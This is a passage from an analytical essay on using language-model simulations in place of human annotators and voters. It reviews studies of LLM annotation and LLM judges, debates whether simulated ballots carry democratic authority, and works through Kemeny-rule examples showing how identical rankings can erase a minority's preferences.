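Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This allowance can decide the result, so a pass means that the model is good enough for its price. Suppose the model does at least as well as Ana on 75 percent of items, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 85 percent. Ana is the better annotator, but with ε at 0.2 the model only has to score above 65 percent, so it wins the comparison if there are enough items.

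Six models took the test on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with different chatbots. This is the dataset closest to the ranking of AI systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might pass. Results also varied within datasets. When describing photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape.

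In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether replacing an annotator with a model changes how much the group agrees. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and averaged the resulting alphas. The model passes if this average is close enough to the all-human group's alpha. The allowed gap depends on how much two separate human groups differ.

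The model passed on MovieLens film ratings (p = 0.004) and failed on PolitiFact, where people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true (p = 0.155). As a control, the researchers also replaced one person with random labels.

| Dataset | People only | One person replaced by GPT-4o mini | One person replaced by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (19 people) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
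| PolitiFact (43 people) | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

He and colleagues say the results differ because a model can pick up common opinions about films from its training text, whereas checking facts takes knowledge and evidence. They also found that GPT-4o mini avoided the labels at either end of the truth scale. Their explanation may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it. On PolitiFact, the model changed average agreement by only 0.002. It failed largely because the figures varied so much, including the margin, which was 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repeated trials.

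### Replacing one annotator and replacing all of them

The PolitiFact figures also show that replacing a single annotator may reveal little about the replacement's quality. Substituting random labels lowered agreement only from 0.098 to 0.090. He and colleagues derive that the effect of replacing one annotator shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, which makes a bad rater harder to detect in a larger group.

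Replacing all 43 people with copies of one set of GPT-4o mini's labels would raise alpha from about 0.1 to 1, because everyone's labels would be identical. A model can therefore pass as one member of a group and still be useless for simulating the whole group.

The alternative annotator test has the same limitation for a different reason. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model always gives the annotators' most common answer when the test scores labels by exact matches. In the earlier example, the nine voters' most common answer is ABC, so nine copies of the ideal model would cast nine identical ABC ballots. Those ballots matched the human result only under some rules.

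Whether passing the test justifies replacing all the annotators therefore depends on what the labels are for. If each item has a correct label that the annotators are trying to find, one model that always gives the majority answer is enough. If the labels are ballots, the minority's answers are part of the data, and a model that removed them would leave the city unable to tell a 51 percent majority from a unanimous vote. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues recommend other methods, including ways to test whether a model can represent a range of opinions.

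### Whether human labels deserve priority

Correction and testing both treat human labels as the standard. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) dispute this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one classification task from each of 14 political science studies. One task, for example, was to decide whether a text contains negative campaigning. Each of the three researchers labelled 100 texts per task without consulting the others, and 13 models followed the same written instructions. For comparison, 165 crowd workers labelled smaller sets.

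In the seven tasks on which the researchers agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha with each other was 0.28, and the same models had an alpha with them between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than these models did.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the tasks with higher agreement, a model matched one researcher's label about 89 percent of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66 percent when they didn't. Clearer instructions for one task raised the researchers' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, so a researcher shouldn't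 assume the model is wrong whenever it differs from a person.

This is a fair conclusion about applying written definitions to texts, although the researchers had no practice round, and a trained team might have agreed more. The conclusion doesn't carry over to ballots that express claims, because clearer instructions can resolve disagreement about how to label a text but not about whether the rail yard should become a playground or a market.

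Nakamura and colleagues also use a human sample. When some texts have more than one defensible label, they propose reporting a range. If 50 percent of texts clearly contain negative campaigning and another 10 percent are ambiguous, the reported share is between 50 and 60 percent. They estimate the ambiguous share from disagreement among models, then have people assess a random subset and use the difference between the human and model assessments to correct the estimate. This is the same correction as in prediction-powered inference, applied to ambiguity.

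### Kemeny rankings from model judges

Two studies from 2026 apply Kemeny's rule to rankings produced by models. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question using several voting rules and compared the results with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for the closest type of task.

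On a set of general questions, Kemeny's rule had the highest average correlation with the leaderboard, at 0.367, compared with 0.342 for Copeland, 0.302 for Borda and 0.313 for the best single judge. By Kendall's tau, it came second at 0.362, behind Dodgson's rule at 0.370. Dodgson's rule scores an option by how many swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots would make it a Condorcet winner. The correlations varied so widely from question to question that these small differences between the rules mean little.

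The results were stronger when the researchers averaged the Kemeny rankings over a whole dataset. On school mathematics problems, the averaged ranking ordered only one of the 15 pairs among the six models differently from the leaderboard (a tau of 0.867). On a Chinese-language benchmark, it ordered four pairs differently (a tau of 0.467). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranking the models by how many questions they answered correctly came closer to the leaderboard than the averaged ranking did.

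Combining the ballots also reduced the effect of the models' bias towards their own answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku put its own answers in third place on average, while the other models put them about fourth. Its answers also averaged about fourth in the Kemeny rankings, with or without the models' ratings of their own answers. Each model favoured a different candidate, so the other five could outvote it, but combining the ballots would not have removed a bias that all six shared.

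Gao and colleagues checked against human judgment only indirectly, because the leaderboard reflects people's votes on other questions and no person ranked the answers that the models ranked. If a generally weak chatbot wrote the best answer to one question, a judge that ranked that answer first would score worse against the leaderboard. The check is reasonable for the overall order of the six models but provides little evidence about the individual ballots.

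Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, relied more heavily on a model judge to test whether a more representative group of human raters produces a better-behaved model. Sortition is selection by lottery, often with quotas, as for a citizens' assembly. From 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched the US adult population in age, religion and five other characteristics. They trained one model on the panel's ratings, one on ratings from an existing US-representative subset, one on everyone's ratings weighted by each person's chance of selection, and one on everyone's ratings unweighted. The comparison also included an untrained model.

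The standard was a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, shuffling the answers each time. This produced 15,000 rankings. Six ways of combining them, including Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, gave the same order: panel, US subset, weighted, unweighted, untrained.

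The training used human ratings and the principles drew on human votes, but Sana and colleagues report no human check of GPT-5.2's rankings. They report that the judges' rankings agreed with one another (average tau 0.776). All of those judges were GPT-5.2, so this agreement measures the model's consistency with itself and doesn't establish that its rankings match human ones.

The agreement among the six methods is also weak evidence, because some of them were almost bound to agree. The study's Copeland score counts wins and losses over all the individual comparisons, whereas Copeland's rule counts majority contests. Since every ranking covers every pair, the study's score is the Borda count on another scale. For example, the panel-trained model averages 2.459 of a possible 4 Borda points, and dividing by 4 gives its Copeland win rate of 0.615. Similarly, the Mallows model selects the ranking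 under which the ballots are most likely, which is the same as the Kemeny ranking.

Even six unrelated rules would not have validated the ballots, because a voting rule only processes the ballots it receives. If most of GPT-5.2's rankings favoured a style of answer that people dislike, every reasonable rule would put that style near the top. Agreement among rules shows that the ballots contain a clear order, but a fault in the simulation can produce that agreement. For example, Borda and Copeland agree with Kemeny on nine copies of ABC only because the copies leave out the voters' disagreement.

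In the study's closest result, GPT-5.2 preferred the answers of the model with weighted ratings to those of the model with unweighted ratings 52 percent of the time. It also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time, so a modest bias in the judge could be as large as the effect. Confirming a 2-point lead with a standard error of 1 point would take about 2,500 human comparisons, or at least 1,000 if the analyst combined them with a model judge that agreed with people 90 percent of the time.

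## The view that a simulated ballot cannot count as a vote

Suppose a model could forecast every resident's ballot perfectly. The city runs it, publishes the Kemeny ranking of the ten rail yard proposals and starts building the playground. On the strictest view, the city still hasn't held a vote, because the residents never made the decisions that the model predicted.

A binding vote gives the city a permission or an instruction that it didn't have before, much as a signature on a lease creates an obligation. Even if a landlord correctly predicts that a tenant would sign, the tenant owes no rent until she does. A simulated ballot is also only a prediction, and a human reference sample can't make it binding because the sample only improves the forecast.

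Political theorists have long separated resemblance from authority. *The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) is the usual starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguishes descriptive representation, in which the representative resembles the people represented, from formal representation. Formal representation consists of authorisation (how the representative gained the position) and accountability (whether constituents can punish the representative or get a response). A simulated population could resemble the residents perfectly and have neither authorisation nor accountability. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) similarly separates acting for people, as an elected official does, from portraying them, as a picture does. A simulation that portrays residents accurately does not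 thereby gain the authority to act for them.

Proper authorisation by the city wouldn't guarantee a good simulation either, because Pitkin's formal kind of representation sets no standard for how well a representative behaves.

### Authorisation and consent

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, ask why a highly sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace voting. An example would be something like Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" that works out an election result after questioning one man. Their answer begins with informed consent, which people can give to a transfer of power only if its rules are evident to everyone and each person can see that everyone else understands them. Counting ballots meets this standard because each voter decides how her preference enters the count, and each counts once.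 A language model, by contrast, infers preferences by a process that is very hard to interpret.

Better design would answer part of this objection, although residents would still not have cast the ballots themselves. The city could publish the simulated ballots so that anyone could recompute the Kemeny ranking, and it could let each resident look up the ballot attributed to her. She wouldn't know why the model had put the market first, but ordinary ballots don't reveal anyone's reasons either.

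But elected officials also decide for people who voted against them, and a citizens' assembly speaks for people who had no part in choosing its members. Some theorists count selection by lottery as a form of authorisation. So it can't be a general requirement that people choose their representatives individually. However, people who voted for the losing side in an election had a ballot of equal weight and can try again next time, and an assembly usually gets its role from a government that voters can remove.

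A simulation could gain authority in the same indirect way. The elected council could pass an ordinance binding itself to the simulated result, or the residents could approve the method in a referendum. The result would then have the same kind of authority as a planning officer's decision. This is a concession, because the lack of authorisation isn't inherent in the technology. But the authority would come from the ordinance, and the simulated ballots would only be the method it prescribed. The city also couldn't simulate the vote that adopts the method, since that vote would itself need authorisation.

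Revel and Pénigaud add that authorisation has to be conditional. If people believed a system was wiser than they were, they would feel unqualified to overrule it and would defer to it blindly. This worry is serious for a superintelligent adviser but less so for a forecast of the residents' own ballots, particularly if the ordinance expires after one decision.

Voters have already had a few chances to authorise AI politicians and have shown little interest. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists several, including SAM in New Zealand, Leader Lars in Denmark and an "AI Mayor" in Tama City, near Tokyo, and finds that they drew more media attention than votes. In Tama City, support fell in later elections. Each project offered a single system to represent everybody, so their failure is weak evidence about AI delegates that individuals control.

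### The right to reconsider, abstain or surprise

A resident who has always favoured the market can change her mind on the way to the polling station, and a model that works from her past answers may miss this. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem, value lock-in, in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*. For example, a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' concerns about privacy shifted after March of that year. They class this as a practical obstacle that technical progress may overcome, and a perfect forecast would indeed include every change of mind.

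A harder problem is that holding a vote changes what people want. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are sympathetic to AI proxies, but in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025) they acknowledge that preferences form through education, discussion and debate. If the city cancels the vote, it also cancels most of the campaign in which residents would have formed their views on the rail yard. The forecaster must then assume a campaign, and different campaigns could produce different winners, so there may be no single set of ballots for even a perfect model to predict.

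Deliberative polls also estimate a hypothetical opinion. Organisers bring a sample of the public together to learn about and discuss an issue, then treat their answers as what the public would think under good conditions. But real people do the thinking, and they can reach a conclusion that nobody anticipated.

Simulated ballots also have trouble representing abstention. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, notes that people often have legitimate reasons to abstain and that abstaining can send a powerful message. If half the city boycotted the rail yard vote because the council had left out affordable housing, a simulation that gave every resident a ballot would erase the protest. A simulation that also predicted who would stay home would preserve the protest, but it would also leave out residents who stayed home for any other reason.

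Low turnout is the best argument for filling in missing ballots. Schneier and Sanders point out that less affluent groups often participate less, and they argue that equal access to AI proxies could give everyone a more equal say. Pournaras reports a study that varied how many voters abstained and how many of those abstainers were represented by AI. The voting methods he calls fair were more resilient to the AI's errors than the standard majoritarian method, and better at preserving winning projects that would have lost without the AI-represented voters. This is useful evidence about voting rules, but it doesn't show that the abstainers wanted to be counted. A person who stays at home keeps the right to vote next time, but that right loses some of its value if a model votes whenever she doesn't.

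A digital delegate that a voter appoints herself avoids much of this objection. Schneier and Sanders imagine a proxy that votes when its owner's position is clear and asks her when it isn't. It could also predict her answer to a new question and check the prediction with her, so that she and the proxy both learn how often it needs to consult her.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a working platform of this kind. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent joins open discussions for which this record seems sufficient, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed consensus statements. The platform then picks the winning statement using Schulze's rule. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agents have submitted, and the platform then recalculates the result. Each week, it emails users the recent action by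 their agent that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

The users have consented in general, but they may not know about most of the discussions their agents join. When someone adds a new statement, the platform provisionally places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking. The winning statement can therefore depend partly on preferences that no user or agent has expressed.

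The agents' opinions also looked suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores for more similar texts. The average was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase. Agents with longer records of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Similarity is an imperfect test, since people who agree should sound alike, and 33 opinions is a small sample. Still, the results suggest that the opinions partly reflect the model instead of the user. If so, the right to overrule a delegate gives little protection to a user who never reads the email.

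### Accountability for the simulated electorate

An election office decides who is eligible to vote, but an office that runs a simulated election effectively fills in the ballots too. It picks the model, decides which facts go into the personas, words the question and chooses how to handle inconsistent answers. If one persona template gives a playground 52 percent of the vote against a market and another gives it 48 percent, the choice of template determines which one wins.

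These choices wouldn't matter with a perfect model, because any two correct forecasts are the same. But *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that analysts can't check a prediction against events that never happen, such as a cancelled vote.

They also warn that even an accurate simulation can be dangerous. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services for them or deport them more effectively. Better predictions would make it easier for the city to test hundreds of descriptions of the market on simulated residents, then show real residents only the most persuasive.

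Revel and Pénigaud object that a language model can't answer for a decision, because it bears no moral responsibility and has no stable position to defend. That seems true but not decisive, because the officials who use the model could answer for the decision, as they can when they use a voting machine. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, distinguishes accountability as giving reasons from accountability as facing sanctions. Residents could still punish a council that relied on simulated ballots by voting it out at the next election, provided that election used human voters.

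Getting reasons would be harder. Luo and colleagues expect the developer, the body that commissioned the simulation and the policymaker to blame one another. They add that legal remedies for discrimination in the United States require a decision traceable to an identifiable actor. They therefore want a public record of who made each important choice, validation by someone independent of the commissioning body, and a formal way for affected people to contest the simulation and its use.

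Human consultations have similar weaknesses. According to Revel and Pénigaud, only about 8 to 13 percent of people invited to citizens' assemblies typically accept, and the organisers select the experts, set the priorities and control the pace. Assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions they receive, but their members can complain in public or walk out. According to Agnew and colleagues, the powers of human participants include the rights to withhold data, opt out, express discontent and resist. Replacing the participants with simulations gives some of these powers to the developers and eliminates others, including the ability to tell the press that a consultation was rigged.

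*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that a simulation should be compared with the realistic alternative, which may be no consultation at all or one that commercial or political interests can take over. US agencies, for example, have received millions of public comments, many of them fake or manipulated. This argument gives an official who would otherwise consult nobody a good reason to look at a simulation, but it gives a city little reason to cancel a vote it is able to hold.

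### Groups spoken for without being asked

Simulating hostel residents who rarely come to public meetings could exclude their views, even if the aim is to include them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Training text rarely records its author's identity, and text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders, so a persona may reproduce what others think of the group. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how a person with impaired vision views immigration, its answer focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

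The models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better, but Wang and colleagues also base their argument on the history of people speaking for others. For example, carers and relatives of autistic people have advocated for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for inclusion and less stigma was ignored. Wang and colleagues add that asking a model to answer "as" a member of a group treats that identity as what explains a person's opinions.

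Perfect prediction would remove the caricature, but it wouldn't give the group power, which Agnew and colleagues regard as the point of inclusion. They hold that participants should help set the agenda as well as answer questions. A simulated hostel resident might rank the ten proposals exactly as a real resident would, but the real resident could also ask at a meeting why none of them includes a clinic.

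Pitkin defined representing as acting in people's interest "in a manner responsive to them". A simulation that hostel residents can't see, correct or reject doesn't meet that definition, even if it gets their interest right. An older view allows representing people without consulting them. Pitkin describes how Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, treated political interests as objective and "unattached" to particular people. On that view, anyone who understood the residents' interest could represent it.

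Speaking for a group without its authorisation can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Wendy Salkin's work on informal representatives, who speak for a group only because an audience treats them as its representatives. She thinks there are strong reasons to allow representatives from outside the group when its members cannot be present, when speaking would burden them unreasonably or expose them to serious harm, or when they ask for an outsider. Hostel residents without immigration papers might have good reason to avoid a public meeting. Even then, the city could first try an anonymous survey. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may want to give up their role, but say that a truly inclusive process would include asking them.

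The objection is weakest when a simulation represents those who cannot take part at all. Schneier and Sanders suggest AI representatives for future generations and animals, who have no vote for a simulation to replace. People would still have to decide who builds the representative and which interests it advances.

### Four uses and their different demands

A city that uses simulated ballots to predict an election needs much less justification than one that uses them to abolish it.

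| Use | What it requires | Arguments that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a vote | An accurate total and a clear label | Standing, if the forecast caricatures a group |
| Advising a decision-maker | Accuracy, a record of who chose what, outside validation and a chance to object | Accountability and standing |
| Filling in for absent voters with their consent | Accuracy for each person, notice, and the power to overrule or abstain | Reconsideration, and accountability for whoever runs the delegates |
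| Replacing the vote | Accuracy, safeguards for those affected, and authorisation by a real vote that people can later reverse | All four |

A forecast based on simulated ballots works like an opinion poll. Nobody thinks a poll authorises the winner, and its mistakes soon become clear once the real votes are counted. The forecast therefore raises no question about whether voters consented to the outcome, although a bad one could still influence the campaign.

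Advice is riskier because no vote follows to correct it. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes companies and researchers working with stand-ins for public opinion, including systems that predict how neighbourhoods will respond to zoning reforms. The official who receives the prediction still decides in principle, but Luo and colleagues doubt that this is always so in practice, because legislators who can't question the model's assumptions may defer to it. A result first treated as provisional can also enter the policy record and become the baseline for later work. Luo and colleagues would keep simulations of marginalised groups out of significant policy roles unless those communities had helped to calibrate and validate them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) goes further and concludes from its results that simulated participants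 shouldn't stand in for the public in policy decisions.

Filling in for absent voters is much easier to defend when they have consented, as with the artificial delegates for committee members, but the number of people who use the service also matters. If three of twenty committee members send delegates, the other seventeen still deliberate and decide, but if most of a city's voters send them, the delegates decide the outcome. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people struggle to judge potential delegates and that delegation concentrates influence. It favors AI that helps citizens express their views over AI that speaks for them. If most delegates ran on one model, an update by its developer could change thousands of ballots at once, even though every voter had freely chosen a delegate.

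Simulated ballots need a substitute for the voters' own authorisation only when they replace the vote. An ordinance could provide that substitute, and publishing the ballots and letting residents contest them would help with accountability. These measures would still not give residents the campaign that comes before a real vote.

### When ballots rate AI answers

Most of the objection doesn't apply when a ballot is only a judgement about quality. Annotators who check whether a chatbot's summary matches an article aren't exercising a right to decide the result, so nobody loses that right if a more accurate model replaces them.

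Raters may answer a very different question on the same form. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to hide a relationship from her parents, and one answer helps her while the other refuses. Raters may agree on all the facts and still prefer different answers because they want AI systems to treat people differently. If the developer trains a model on thousands of such ratings, the ratings help determine how it treats millions of users. These ballots therefore express claims about how AI systems should treat people, including people who never rated anything.

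Hiring human raters doesn't settle who has the authority to make these choices, because the developer picks the raters and the public neither elects them nor draws them by lot. Replacing them with simulated raters therefore removes no public authorisation, but it does remove people who could refuse a task or report a bad instruction.

A developer could separate the two kinds of question by asking people to vote on principles and using models to judge which answers follow them. Sana and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5.2 ranked answers against publicly drafted principles, worked roughly this way. The model then acts like an official applying a law. But a principle such as respect for users' autonomy could support either answer to the teenager, depending on how much independence she should have from her parents. If the model decides that, it is also making the law, so people need to vote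 on some of the hard cases too.

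## What an identical Kemeny ranking does and does not show

Suppose 100 residents rank three proposals for the rail yard. Fifty-five submit ABC and the other 45 submit the reverse, CBA. A model then simulates the same residents and returns 100 ABC ballots. Kemeny's rule gives ABC for both electorates, so the outcomes match, with a Kendall's tau of 1. But the simulated ballots are unanimous and omit the preferences of 45 residents.

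On the permissive view, the substitution could be acceptable because the city wanted a ranking and got the right one. In practice, it depends on what else the city does with the ballots and how much reason one match gives to expect another.

### How much the rule discards

Kemeny's rule adds up disagreements pair by pair, so two profiles with the same pairwise counts always have the same Kemeny ranking.

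Ignoring who cast which ballot, 100 voters ranking three options can produce 96,560,646 profiles. Each of the three pairs can split in 101 ways, so there are at most 101³ = 1,030,301 sets of pairwise counts. Not all of these can occur, because every ballot must be a consistent ranking. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues note in *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate* that N(A, C), the number of voters who prefer A to C, is at least N(A, B) + N(B, C) minus the number of voters. If 80 of the 100 prefer A to B and 80 prefer B to C, at least 60 must prefer A to C. Limits of this kind leave 686,901 possible sets. Leaving ties aside, Kemeny's rule maps these sets to six rankings, so roughly 16 million profiles lead to each ranking.

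Even a perfect match on the pairwise counts leaves a lot open. The divided city shares its counts with 1,080 other profiles, and this is one of them:

| Ranking | Divided city | Another city with the same pairwise counts |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 55 | 10 |
| ACB | 0 | 22 |
| BAC | 0 | 23 |
| BCA | 0 | 22 |
| CAB | 0 | 23 |
| CBA | 45 | 0 |

In both cities, 55 people prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C and 55 prefer A to C. But B has no first places in the divided city and 45 in the other, where it wins under plurality. Anyone who only asked residents to compare two proposals at a time could not tell the cities apart. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) proves more generally that some scoring rules (rules that award points by position) are impossible to compute when each question covers only a limited number of options. Some sets of profiles produce identical answers to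 every such question, even though each candidate wins in one of the profiles.

It would be a mistake to treat this as a flaw peculiar to Kemeny's rule that a better rule would fix. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that it is the only rule for producing rankings with three properties:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
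- Consistency: if two separate groups arrive at the same ranking, the combined group arrives at it too.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers x to y, the rule never puts y immediately above x. If the voters split evenly on two neighbouring options, the rule accepts either order.

These properties make the rule's result depend only on the pairwise counts. Suppose two groups, P and Q, have the same counts, and a third group, R, has ballots that exactly offset theirs. P and R together are tied on every pair, so the rule accepts every ranking for them, and the same is true of Q and R. Adding Q and R to P therefore can't change P's result, and likewise adding P and R to Q can't change Q's. Both additions produce the same combined electorate, so P and Q must have the same result.

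We can also work backwards from pairwise results to ballots, using a pair of ballots that Young and Levenglick describe. One ranks x first, y second and the rest in some order, and the other ranks the rest in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two ballots cancel on every pair except x and y. David McGarvey used this idea in 1953 to show that any pattern of pairwise majorities, including a cycle, can come from some electorate. Bernard Debord later extended the result to the sizes of the majorities, provided the margins are all even or all odd.

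Someone who knew only which proposal won each of the city's 45 head-to-head contests could therefore write 90 ballots that reproduce all 45 results. If the majorities contain no cycle, those ballots produce the same Kemeny ranking as the residents' own, even though the residents may hold none of the 90 opinions.

### What the missing voters change

The 45 missing people do not change the Kemeny ranking, but they greatly affect several other decisions the city might base on the same ballots.

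| Rule | 55 ABC and 45 CBA | 100 ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | ABC | ABC |
| Borda | ABC | ABC |
| Plurality | A | A |
| Fewest last places | B | A and B tie |
| Two seats by single transferable vote | A and C | A and B |
| Squared Kemeny | ACB and BAC tie | ABC |

Suppose the rail yard has room for two of the proposals and the city wants to choose them proportionally. Under the single transferable vote, a proposal needs 34 of the 100 votes to win a place, because three proposals can't all reach 34. With the human ballots, A has 55 first places and C has 45, so both are elected. With the simulated ballots, A has all 100 first places, and its surplus of 66 passes to B, which takes the second place. The simulated ballots therefore elect the larger camp's top two choices instead of each camp's favourite.

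B clearly wins among the human voters when last places are counted, because nobody ranks it last. B is also the common ground by Chooi and colleagues' veto standard, if the three proposals are the whole pool. A group the size of the 45 CBA voters can block a proposal if it prefers more than 55 percent of the pool to that proposal. The CBA voters prefer two of the three proposals (67 percent) to A, so they can block it, but neither camp can block B. The simulated ballots contain no sign that A is divisive or that B would be a compromise.

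The squared Kemeny rule minimises squared distances, an approach Young rejected in favour of the median. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, defend it for cases in which every group should have some influence. Their example is a traveller who wants to sort hotels 60 percent by price, 30 percent by reviews and 10 percent by location. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking by price and ignores the other two criteria, because any ranking with more than half the weight becomes the result. Lederer and colleagues think this is right for elections, but it means Kemeny's rule gives the same result whether a ranking has 55 percent support or 100 percent.

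The squared Kemeny rule can distinguish a divided electorate from a unanimous one. When voters submit only two different rankings, its result agrees with each ranking on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that ranking's share of the voters, after rounding. Suppose the city's two camps, again split 55 to 45, ranked all ten proposals in exactly opposite orders. The squared Kemeny ranking would agree with the larger camp on 25 of the 45 pairs. If every simulated rater gave the larger camp's ranking, the result would agree with that camp on all 45.

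Lederer and colleagues found a similar contrast with messier ballots. They generated profiles with three quarters of the rankings from one cluster of opinion and a quarter from another. The Kemeny rankings fell inside the larger cluster, while the squared rule's rankings fell between the two. The squared rule isn't a complete check, though. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) gives a profile in which it also leaves a group with no representation.

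The missing voters matter even to a city that only ever uses Kemeny's rule, because opinions change. If six of the 55 ABC voters switch to CBA, the residents' ranking reverses. The same six switches in the simulation leave 94 ballots for ABC, so its ranking stays the same. A simulation that matched the residents' ranking in spring could therefore be wrong by autumn, even if it correctly predicted every voter who switched.

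Simulated ballots that give the right ranking on their own can also produce the wrong one when they are added to human ballots, as they are when delegates fill in for absent voters. Suppose the 100 residents are all absent, and 60 others vote in person, 10 for ABC and 50 for CBA. With the absent residents' true ballots, CBA wins by 95 to 65. With the simulated ones, ABC wins by 110 to 50, although both sets of ballots rank ABC first for the absent residents alone.

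*Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) studies this problem for real elections, in which districts report their results separately or some votes arrive late. It defines two profiles as equivalent under a rule if they have the same winner no matter which further ballots are added to both. For Kemeny's rule and others like it, this happens only when all the pairwise counts are equal. If two groups of 100 voters differ on even one count, some batch of 101 further ballots would give them different winners. The paper adds that the question is trivial if no more ballots are coming, since for almost every rule the least information that determines the winner is the winner's name. Checking for a match on a single winner tests only whether that name is the same.

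Something like the erased minority has appeared in real data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model made each choice 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally sided with the human majority, but they often departed from it over dependants. Minority answers made up 17.31 percent of the human responses, compared with 0.24 to 6.19 percent of the models' responses, depending on the model. The models had no personas, so their 60 runs were not a simulated population. Still, using those answers as ballots would have given the right winner on the age questions and a false impression of near-unanimity.

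### Accurate ballots and a reversed ranking

Predicting most ballots correctly doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. Suppose the city is almost evenly split, with 51 people for ABC and 49 for CBA. A model predicts 98 of the 100 ballots correctly but predicts CBA for two of the ABC voters. The simulated count is then 49 to 51, so the Kemeny ranking changes from ABC to CBA, and its tau with the real voters' ranking is −1.

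A model can also get every voter's ballot wrong and still produce the same Kemeny ranking. In the earlier city, with 55 people for ABC and 45 for CBA, suppose the model assigns ACB to 28 of the ABC voters, BAC to the other 27, and ABC to all 45 CBA voters. Every ballot is wrong, and 45 are exactly reversed. But A beats B by 73 to 27, B beats C by 72 to 28, and everyone ranks A above C, so the Kemeny ranking is still ABC.

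The closer the vote, the fewer wrong ballots it takes to change the result. If 100 voters form two opposite camps, a 51 to 49 result is reversed when two ballots are wrongly assigned to the losing side. It takes six at 55 to 45 and 31 at 80 to 20. An accuracy figure alone is therefore little help in judging whether the ranking is right. A developer who reports that a model predicts 90 percent of ballots correctly should also report how close the contests were.

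Ratings create a further difficulty. Suppose three people score two chatbot answers out of 10.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Answer B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A has the higher average, but two of the three raters prefer B. Even if a model predicted both averages exactly, a developer who relied on them would be wrong about which option the majority prefers. Averages are the right target if the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction and trusts that a 10 means the same to everybody, but not if the developer is going to apply Kemeny's rule or any other rule based on majorities.

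Predicting the whole distribution of scores for each answer doesn't solve this, because the majority depends on which scores come from the same person. Suppose the three raters give A scores of 1, 2 and 3. B wins by two to one if the same raters, in the same order, give it 2, 3 and 1, but A wins by two to one if they give B 3, 1 and 2. In both cases, each answer receives one 1, one 2 and one 3.

Using a human reference sample to correct a model's average score for each answer separately won't recover the majority preference. The analyst has to estimate the share of people who rate answer A above answer B, which requires human raters who have seen both.

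### How much evidence a match carries

Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways, so a random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the human ranking. With five options, the chance is 1 in 120, so a match looks impressive.

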